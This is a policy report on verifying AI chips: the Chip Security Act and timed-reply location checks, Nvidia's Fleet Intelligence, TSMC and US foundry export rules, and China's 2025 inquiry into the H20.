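| Confidential computing on the H100 | New circuits, then software | About 2 years from the chip's announcement to general release of the software | Nvidia; customers who accept slower computing | Cloud customers, cloud providers and Nvidia |
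| Caliptra | New shared circuit | Over 3 years to the first expected chips | The founders and the companies that add it to their chips | Cloud providers with many suppliers; suppliers that avoid building several designs |
| A800 | Slower links on an existing design | 1 month | Chinese buyers; Nvidia | Nvidia, which kept its sales |
| H800 | Slower links on an existing design | 5 months | Chinese buyers; Nvidia | Nvidia |
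| H20 | Most of the computing speed removed from an existing design | About 4 months to orders, 6 or more to larger deliveries | Chinese buyers; Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Mining-limited cards | Limit in firmware and drivers, with checks in the chip | Unknown | Miners; Nvidia | Gamers and Nvidia |

Designers took from one month to more than three years to build in these features and limits. Whether the necessary circuits already existed explains more of that range than revenue does, since revenue mattered in every case. Caliptra's backers included two of the biggest chip buyers in the world, but it still missed its original target by about two years. Delays like this are normal for new designs. Wang's *Between Spark and Silicon* cites a 2024 survey in which 75% of chip projects ran late.

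Nvidia produced the A800 in a month, but a new verification circuit would take longer. A government could reasonably expect that speed only for a change that reuses existing parts, such as firmware that answers location challenges with a key already in the chip. Even then, the two-year wait for the H100's confidential computing software suggests that complicated security firmware can take as long as a new chip.

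These cases also include only features that companies decided to build. Proposals that designers rejected in private leave no public record, so the cases can't show how often designers refuse.

A more serious objection is that every one of these changes helped the designer sell chips, while verification might help only outsiders. Confidential computing partly answers this, because cloud providers pay for it even though it lets outsiders check the company that owns the chips. But those outsiders are paying customers. A foreign government verifying a treaty doesn't rent the servers, and the operator gains nothing from convincing it unless the treaty offers something in return.

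The export chips are a better answer, because the US government wasn't buying them either. It changed Nvidia's incentives by blocking sales of the unmodified versions. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that verification could instead give chip companies more customers, if governments relaxed export controls on chips they could monitor. They add that governments might need extremely high confidence before removing existing controls. They also see a direct commercial use for monitoring. Nvidia's terms of service restrict the use of its gaming cards in data centers, and a monitoring feature could help the company enforce them, much as the mining limit helped it sell to gamers and miners separately.

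Under government pressure, chip designers meet the wording of a rule, which may not be what the government wanted. The A800 kept all of the A100's computing speed, and the H20 came in 1.3% under the threshold. If a rule required only that chips can attest to their identity, Nvidia could comply with chips it already sells. A government that wanted to know how many operations a chip had performed would have to require that count in the rule and include a test that the chip must pass.

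Rules can also change before a new circuit is ready. The October 2023 rule made the A800 unsellable in China less than a year after Nvidia confirmed the chip existed, though Nvidia had put only a few months of work into it. A designer would risk much more on a verification circuit that takes three years to reach customers, because the same government could change its rules in that time. A designer that doubts the rule will last has good reason to wait.

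## Location checks: Nvidia and the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show that they have not been smuggled to China or another restricted country. It is the fullest public test so far of whether chip designers will accept verification their customers haven't asked for. The industry's main trade association opposed the bill, and for a long time Nvidia would not endorse it. By December 2026, Nvidia was requiring some of its customers to use a location tool, and Congress was close to voting on the bill.

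### The smuggling behind the bill

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Prosecutors and journalists have since documented a good deal of diversion. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* that they have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes.

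The known schemes give only a minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those were all H100s working together, they could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a week.

Trade records also suggest that chips were smuggled to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, but trade statistics can also disagree for innocent reasons.

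Smuggling is easy partly because Nvidia often doesn't sell to the final user. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching that user. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) told Transformer that a shell company in a country such as Malaysia typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, also traced restricted Nvidia chips to purchases by universities.

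The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, uses trade records, intelligence, tips and a limited number of overseas inspections to look for smuggling. Location checks would help BIS decide which chips to investigate.

### How a timed reply limits a chip's location

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. Suppose that a server sends a chip a random number and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had to travel both ways, so it spent at most 5 milliseconds going in each direction, and the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away:

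maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the server is in Singapore, this reply rules out China, because even the southern Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers away. The chip could still be in Malaysia or Indonesia. Radio signals travel faster than signals in fiber, at about 300 kilometers per millisecond, but using radio would only raise the limit to 1,500 kilometers.

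The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer than the limit allows. Another computer near the server cannot answer for the chip without the chip's secret key.

A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested, the cable may take a detour, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. These delays matter most near a restricted country. Hanoi is about 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a trusted server there would need to receive the chip's reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. Regulators would therefore need trusted servers, called landmarks, close to the data centers they want to check.

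The 2024 IAPS paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares timed replies with two alternatives. GPS can be accurate to about 3 meters, but its signals may not reach a chip inside a data center, and about $200 of equipment can fake them. Methods that use nearby cell towers, wifi routers or internet addresses rely on insecure systems and typically require an antenna. Timed replies are accurate only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometers, but they are harder to fake and probably need no new hardware.

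IAPS warns that a smuggler could fool location checks with dark fiber, which is spare cable that can serve as a fast private link. Suppose officials assume internet traffic covers only 100 kilometers per millisecond because of detours and congestion. They would read a 10-millisecond reply as a distance of 500 kilometers, when a chip on a direct private cable could be 1,000 kilometers away. Officials can avoid this mistake by always using the physical limit on signal speed, but then each reply rules out less territory and they need more landmarks.

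Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, in which neighboring systems regularly confirm that they are still together. A smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid notice. This method doesn't show where the group is, so it would work best alongside timed replies.

Researchers have demonstrated timed replies on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google. James Petrie, who co-wrote the flexHEG cost estimates, told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, the necessary key is already in the chip. IAPS estimated that a full rollout could take as little as six months.

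### What the act would require

The most detailed public version is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor in the House, offered in June. Congressional negotiators may have changed some of its terms since. The table shows its deadlines and the dates they would fall on if the president signs the act in late December 2026.

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department must or may do | Date |
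|---|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Report to Congress on the possible mechanisms, their costs and the ones it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules | September 2027 |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism for exported chips | December 2027 |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more years | Assess whether chips need stronger mechanisms | December 2028 to December 2031 |
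| Up to 2 years after an assessment | May require the stronger mechanisms | December 2030, if based on the first assessment |

The requirement applies when someone exports an advanced data-center AI chip, sends it on to another country or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips that stay in the United States are exempt. A chip already abroad would not need a mechanism unless it changed hands or moved to another country.

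Huizenga's definition of a "chip security mechanism" is broad, covering both timed replies and periodic on-site audits. A US company can instead certify that it still controls all its chips abroad, if Commerce is satisfied that its control is secure. Amazon or Microsoft might therefore comply without running a location check on any chip. Commerce can also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions.

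The text leaves open which companies the rule would cover, and Commerce must ask for public comments on that question. The mechanism requirements do not apply to a company that only makes the chips, such as TSMC, although Commerce could ask anyone involved in manufacturing for information. Breaking the rule would count as a violation of US export control law.

Huizenga's text also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a feature that stops the chip from working outside an approved area). Nor does it direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the bill does not clearly prohibit Commerce from requiring them,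 and it leaves the department's powers under other laws in place.

Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found that they unduly burdened US competitiveness, were inconsistent with national security, and could not be fixed with other export powers. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### How the bill changed on its way to a vote

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill in May 2025 with a deadline of 180 days. Two months later the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. The text then became more flexible:

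- The August 2025 version, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to a year. It still required a mechanism that "permits location verification".
- The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 required "reliable verification" of whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". On-site audits were one way to comply.
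- The June 2026 version limits the requirement to what is consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress.

By June, the bill had changed from requiring location verification to requiring some reliable means of detecting smuggling. It would give Commerce considerable control over how demanding the rule was.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act then attached it to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The July article *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed three chip bills that senators planned to include: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress power over advanced chip exports, and the MATCH Act would push US allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

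A senior House Republican released the negotiated defense bill on December 8, 2026. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) confirms that all three chip bills are in the text. As of December 9, both chambers still had to hold final votes.

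### How the industry's position changed

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies, joined other trade groups in asking the House to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility first. The 210-day assessment in the June 2026 text gives them part of what they asked for.

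In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring tool for chip owners, and confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in. The company would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

Three months later the SIA called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the tool its largest member had already announced. But the SIA also represents designers that may have no such tool, and a product that willing customers install is easier to provide than a check that must work on every exported chip.

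Several technology companies disagreed with the SIA and signed a letter supporting the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. One was GeoComply, which sells location checks and so could gain business from the law.

In November, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately called the measures feasible, and recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account is weaker evidence than a statement from Nvidia would be, but it fits what Nvidia did next.

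Around December 1, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence if they are based outside the United States. The tool will verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for BIS audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

Two days later, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). When the committee's chairman asked about smuggling, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

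Nvidia made these changes while Congress was investigating the company and preparing to vote, so they are weak evidence of what it would have done without that pressure. Nvidia also kept control of the tool and of which customers must use it. The new requirement covers neoclouds but not universities or shell companies that buy servers through resellers, so it could miss some of the main smuggling routes.

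### What location checks would cost

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, is the most thorough comparison of the options. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen considered inspections in person, by mail and by video, as well as inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each method was accurate, secure and repeatable, and whether outsiders could verify its results. Only in-person inspections and geolocation by timed replies met all four criteria.

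They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would find. Timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. This result comes from a model, and nobody has yet run a timed-reply system on this scale. CSET recommends using inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS had estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

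The number of landmarks explains much of the difference. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for only ten servers for four years. A small network might be enough to show that chips in a few countries are not in China, but not to check chips around the world. Renting capacity on existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, could reduce the cost.

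Besides landmark servers, a system like the one CSET recommends needs people to keep track of where each chip should be, investigate chips that fail to reply and inspect some of them in person. This work could easily cost more than the servers.

Even so, the landmarks are cheap by the chip industry's standards. At $12.5 million a year, they would cost about as much as Nvidia's data-center business brings in as revenue in 15 minutes. Checking one million exported chips would cost $12.50 per chip each year. The SIA's objection to the cost makes more sense if the cost includes lost foreign sales.

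CSET suggests that BIS let companies choose their own methods at first, then decide after a test period whether to require a particular one. It also wants a single organization to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise a distributor could resell a chip and leave nobody accountable for it. Finally, CSET recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's current arrangement does not meet this recommendation, because Nvidia would be using its own tool to check its own customers.

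### Objections to the checks

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could make chips less secure. New firmware that answers outside messages gives attackers something more to probe. However, software experts cited in Nellis and Martina's *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* said that Nvidia could add location verification without compromising security. A timed reply needs only a signature from the chip, not access to the customer's data. The risk depends on how well Nvidia writes the firmware, which is a reason to have outsiders test it.

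The SIA also warns that "unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. Foreign customers might turn to Huawei, and Chinese officials have already questioned Nvidia about tracking. IAPS thinks location checks could instead help trade, because the US might not need such broad export restrictions if it could see where chips went. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend ways to relax controls for chips with the mechanisms, without any guarantee that it would relax them.

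Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* contends that the bill ignores how companies build, deploy and move chips. The broader definition in the later versions partly answers this objection, because it lets companies use audits where timed replies don't work. But it also creates weaknesses. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and Commerce could fix the problem by requiring short-notice inspections.

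A smuggler can also keep a chip offline. BIS would know from the missing reply that something might be wrong, but not where the chip had gone. By then the shell company that bought it may no longer exist. Location checks are therefore better at exposing smuggling routes than at recovering chips, and they would be most useful if they flagged a suspicious buyer before its next order.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department announced a separate rule on remote access in November 2026, and the defense bill would require licenses for such access.

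### Why new silicon remains untested

The Chip Security Act would require very little change to chip design. Its first requirement covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and would take effect by December 2027, before Nvidia's Feynman chips are due. Nvidia could comply with firmware, and some of its customers with paperwork. Nvidia's apparent willingness to run location checks is therefore weak evidence that it would agree to add a new circuit.

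The industry's resistance may be more informative. Companies fought the bill for well over a year even though the necessary key was already in the H100 and the landmarks would cost only a few million dollars a year. Engineering costs can't explain much of that resistance. Companies were more plausibly worried about foreign sales and about what the government might demand next, and both worries would also apply to a new circuit.

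The act's later stage comes closer to testing changes to the chip itself. If Commerce used its first assessment to require stronger mechanisms by December 2030, designers would have had four years since enactment, enough time to change a chip. But the act would not direct Commerce to require new location hardware, and companies would probably challenge such a requirement.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs. If the chips themselves had to enforce those licenses, Nvidia would have to build something close to the kill switch it has publicly opposed.

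## TSMC and what a fab would have to do

Nvidia could add a verification circuit to a chip without TSMC's separate consent. TSMC makes chips from the layout a customer sends. It checks that the layout follows its manufacturing rules, but it does not need to know what each block is for.

TSMC's cooperation matters more for the work around the circuit than for the circuit itself. Someone has to register each chip's key, count the chips and confirm that the fab printed the approved design. Nvidia can buy key registration as part of an ordinary manufacturing contract. A government would have to persuade or compel TSMC to accept independent counts, inspectors in the fab or a ban on designs without the circuit.

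### Keys, counts and inspections

A chip normally gets its identity during testing, when a machine first powers it up. The machine can create a secret key and write it into the chip, but whoever runs the machine could keep a copy. It is safer for the chip to generate its own key and release only the public half, which the designer then certifies. Inspectors would still want to watch, because a dishonest tester could register an ordinary computer as an AI chip.

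Nvidia's data-center chips already have such keys, so the extra work would be small. If registration took five more seconds per chip, five million chips would add about 6,900 hours of machine time. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is $1.4 million, or 28 cents per chip.

Counting chips is harder than counting wafers, because the number of usable chips depends on how many dies work. Suppose TSMC prints 1,000 wafers with 60 large dies each, and half of the 60,000 dies work. A tester who reported that only 45% worked could hide 3,000 good chips. Inspectors would have to count the rejected dies as well, or watch workers destroy them. They could also check memory purchases. If each chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, anyone finishing the hidden chips would have to get 24,000 stacks from the three companies that make them.

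Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that tracks every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Governments would halt production at any fab they could not track. Six of the eight treaty proposals they compared include some tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

To show that it printed the approved design, TSMC could give inspectors a hash of the layout file it received, which they would compare with the hash of the design that auditors examined. A match proves only that TSMC received the right file. TSMC then adjusts the shapes so that they print accurately, so the masks never look exactly like the file. Its methods for adjusting them are trade secrets. Inspectors who trust TSMC can take its word for this step, but inspectors from a rival country would have no good way to check the finished chip.

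Inspectors would probably meet less resistance at packaging plants than in the fabs, where they would be close to the secrets of the many phone and PC chip designers that share TSMC's lines.

Refusing designs that lack the circuit would be the biggest change for TSMC. It would have to recognize an AI chip, find the circuit and check that the designer had connected it properly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US export rule for foundries, notes that contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's design file. Even with the file, a foundry may find it hard to judge how powerful the chip is.

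It would be more practical for an independent auditor to examine the design and sign the hash of its layout file. TSMC would print a large AI chip only if the file matched a signed hash, and its engineers would not need to understand the circuit.

### How a TSMC die reached Huawei

TSMC has already made restricted chips for Huawei, apparently without knowing it. US sanctions had stopped the two companies from working together. Reuters' sources, cited by TechSpot, say Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC.

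The arrangement came to light in the fall of 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910B AI chip and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping China chips that were suitable for AI and made with a 7-nanometer or more advanced process.

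The department also investigated TSMC itself. In April 2025, Reuters' sources said the penalty could be $1 billion or more. Fines can reach twice the value of the illegal transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million in illegal transactions.

Companies have settled similar cases for much less than the maximum. Seagate paid $300 million in 2023, about 27% of the more than $1.1 billion in hard drives it had shipped to Huawei. Bosch agreed to pay $36 million, or 50% of its $72 million in sales to Huawei, according to Morales (2026), *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*. At those rates, $500 million of transactions would cost TSMC between $136 million and $250 million. As of early December 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have announced any penalty for TSMC.

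A rule requiring designers to add a verification circuit would probably not have prevented this, because Huawei controlled the design and could have left the circuit out or included one that didn't work. TSMC needed some way to check what its customer said about the chip.

### The US rule for foundries

Before BIS issued the foundry rule in January 2025, foundries relied largely on designers' descriptions of their own chips and on a list of warning signs. One warning sign was a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the restricted performance level. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful.

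The new rule shifted the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a more advanced one, is a restricted AI chip for data centers. The foundry or packaging company needs a US license to export it unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

1. The chip's designer is on a list that BIS has approved, or meets the conditions for an "authorized" designer.
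2. The foundry itself confirms that the packaged chip has fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion.
3. An approved packaging company packages the chip and confirms that it is under the limit.

The limit applies to the whole package. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. A designer could split a chip of that size into three dies of about 27 billion each, but an honest packager would report the total.

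BIS chose these tests because the companies can carry them out. A foundry knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the packager, and neither company has to estimate the chip's performance. A verification circuit is much harder to see from the outside, so a rule requiring one would need something like the auditor's signed hash.

The original list of approved designers has 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon. The list of approved packagers has 24, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Amkor. US agencies considered each company's ownership, export record and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join either list, because BIS thinks they could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

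Smaller designers can become authorized if they are headquartered in Taiwan or in one of the countries that BIS considers reliable export-control partners. They can't have a Chinese parent company, and they must give the foundry information about themselves. Since April 13, 2026, they must also have applied for the approved list. ArentFox Schiff, a US law firm, notes that a designer loses its authorization 180 days after applying. A designer that applied on April 13 would have lost it on October 10 unless BIS had approved the application.

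Foundries must report to BIS every quarter on the restricted chips they make for authorized designers. Each report names the designer, lists its products and gives the number sold. The foundry also answers a questionnaire about the customer, covering warning signs such as a freight company listed as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. BIS gave this job to foundries because so few can make these chips.

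The quarterly reports to BIS leave out approved designers, so BIS cannot learn from them how many chips TSMC makes for Nvidia. A scheme to count the world's AI chips would have to include approved designers' chips too. TSMC already has the manufacturing records, and extending the reports is a much smaller request than letting inspectors into a fab.

BIS published the rule on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. Enforcement seems to have been weaker than the rule itself. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that in August 2026 a House member was still asking the government to make chipmakers check their customers properly.

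### Fewer exemptions since November 2026

Some designers without US approval relied on the transistor-count exemptions. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the US government wanted to stop Chinese-backed companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into pieces below the limit and having Korean or Taiwanese foundries make them.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore narrowed the exemptions, effective November 19. A designer can no longer use either transistor count if it or its ultimate parent is based in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil, or a listed country of concern such as China or Russia. These designers now need US approval, or the foundry needs a license. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote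 Access* (2026), so the details could still change.

TSMC reacted almost immediately, and by November 20 it was halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below until the customers got US licenses, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). That leaves Chinese designers mostly with older 28- and 40-nanometer processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging.

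Samsung also paused some shipments. 박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*, cites a Financial Times report that names ByteDance and Baidu's AI chip business as Samsung customers. The size of the pause is unconfirmed.

The presumption covers many ordinary products. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, says the change threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars. An industry source told the Financial Times that the US would probably license phone chips, but the wait for licenses could seriously disrupt production.

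Foundries can evidently stop filling a whole class of orders within days when US law requires it. A rule against making AI chips without a verification circuit would need a much longer transition, because designers take years to add one. If TSMC refused chips without the circuit from the first day, it would stop making nearly all of today's AI chips.

TSMC's response to the November rule is also limited evidence of how it would treat its biggest customers, because refusing an order from Nvidia would cost it far more than pausing some Chinese orders. The US would probably impose the same requirement on Nvidia directly, with TSMC as a second check.

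### What TSMC has to gain and lose

TSMC makes chips for companies that compete with each other, including Nvidia, AMD and Google. They give TSMC their most valuable designs because they expect it to keep the designs secret and to treat every customer alike. If TSMC volunteered to judge designs or share customer records with governments, some customers might look for another foundry. A legal requirement on all foundries would be safer for TSMC, since no competitor could offer to skip these steps.

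Clear rules also protect TSMC from blame. TSMC said in its annual report for 2024 that its position in the supply chain limits what it can know about who uses its chips. BIS's findings about contracts and packaging support this, although TSMC has an interest in saying so while the Commerce Department is investigating it. BIS says it wrote the January 2025 rule partly because companies had asked for more detailed guidance on checking chips. TSMC is much less likely to make a costly mistake when counting transistors or comparing two hashes than when deciding whether a customer is honest.

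Verification offers TSMC few commercial benefits. Even if looser export controls on monitored chips brought Nvidia more orders, TSMC's packaging lines are too full to handle many more right away. Any inspection that slowed those lines would reduce its sales. The extra testing time is cheap and a government could pay for it, but compensating TSMC for a leaked manufacturing process would be harder.

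The US has strong legal leverage over TSMC even though it is Taiwanese. US export law covers chips made abroad if the factory depends on American technology, software or tools, and BIS says nobody can make advanced chips without them. TSMC said in November that it would comply with the new rules where they applied.

In June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without authorization was not a crime in Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). The government was considering restrictions to match those of the US, but Taiwan's leaders had expressed discomfort about limiting an industry that has made the country's stock market the fifth largest in the world.

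Taiwan's government would have a say in any foreign inspections of TSMC's fabs on the island. It might accept American inspectors in return for security or trade benefits. Chinese inspectors would be far harder to accept, because China claims Taiwan as its territory and the fabs are one of Taiwan's most important assets. A treaty might have to use inspectors from neutral countries or rely on tests of chips after they leave Taiwan.

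### Whether one dominant fab makes agreement easier

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the concentrated supply chain makes it feasible to monitor chip production. No other company can match TSMC's advanced packaging in both scale and yield, and nobody can currently build a secret fab capable of making frontier AI chips. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of plants. But they assess only technical feasibility and leave out the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the main obstacles at TSMC.

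Relying on one company also means one refusal could block the scheme, and that refusal might come from Taiwan's government even if TSMC were willing. If TSMC kept the only register of chips and their keys, a conflict over Taiwan could cut off access to the register as well as the supply of chips. Keeping copies in several countries would protect the register but not the supply of new chips.

Samsung and Intel could provide some of that capacity, but designers can't switch quickly. Each foundry has its own manufacturing rules, so engineers have to redo much of a chip's layout and test it again. This also makes it hard for a designer to avoid a verification rule by leaving TSMC. Samsung already follows the same US rule, and Intel is an American company, so a designer that moved to either would probably face the same requirement.

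China's SMIC is a more serious gap, because Chinese designers that lose access to TSMC and Samsung have more reason to use it. The November rule could therefore move some production away from foundries that cooperate with the US. SMIC is much smaller than TSMC and its processes are less advanced, so it cannot soon replace all of the lost supply.

TSMC's dominance would help the US count chips made outside China or keep Chinese companies from ordering them. It is less useful for a treaty with China. Chinese officials recently saw TSMC halt Chinese orders because of an American rule, so they would have little reason to accept its records without independent checks. The US would want equivalent records from SMIC, and only the Chinese government could make SMIC provide them.

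## The H20 inquiry and trust between the United States and China

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to ask whether anyone abroad could track or switch off the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to fit US export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips allowed this. A US-China agreement that relied on AI chips would raise the same suspicion on both sides, because each government would have to trust chips from companies that the other government can pressure.

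### China's questions about the H20

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, gave two reasons for its concern, according to a translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. US lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features, and American AI experts had said that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents under China's data and network security laws, Xinhua (2025) reported. The regulator gave no technical evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown features.

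The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed. Nvidia had finished designing the H20 long before anyone introduced the bill. But the concern about tracking was technically reasonable. The H20 is based on the H100, which already contained the key needed for timed location checks, so Nvidia could probably have added these checks with new firmware.

The summons came about two weeks after the US lifted its block on H20 sales to China, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia responded that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them".

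*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an early August blog post by Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., went further and argued that no chip should have such features. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. He did not object to monitoring software that customers choose to use. Nvidia's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some foreign customers fits this distinction less well, since those customers know about the tool but can't refuse it.

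A denial from Nvidia can't settle for a Chinese official whether the chip has a kill switch. Nvidia signs the firmware, so a chip without a kill switch today could receive one in an update. The owner could refuse updates, but would then miss security fixes. Documents from Nvidia would show what the company meant to build, but the official would still have to check that the finished chip matched them. The regulator does not appear to have published any findings.

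### The effect on sales

H20 sales almost disappeared. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of the chips in the quarter that ended in April 2025. It told investors that sales were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October, the first full quarter after the summons.

The inquiry explains only part of this fall. The US license requirement had interrupted sales from April to July, which gave Chinese companies time to make other plans. Nvidia blamed geopolitical problems and growing competition in China for the orders that never arrived.

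China's treatment of a later Nvidia chip suggests that Beijing worried about depending on American technology at least as much as about hidden controls. The US eased its rules in January 2026 so that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, China let in the first deliveries only in August and licensed imports case by case.

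Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2% of its data-center revenue. It then stopped shipping them. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain why.

By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, far more than the licensed sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. The count may be too high, or Nvidia may not have recorded all the chips as sold.

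Chinese companies still want Nvidia's hardware. AsiaOne reports that the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. It was mainly the Chinese government that held back purchases. The government's two worries overlap, because a country that depends on foreign chips has more to lose if someone can switch them off.

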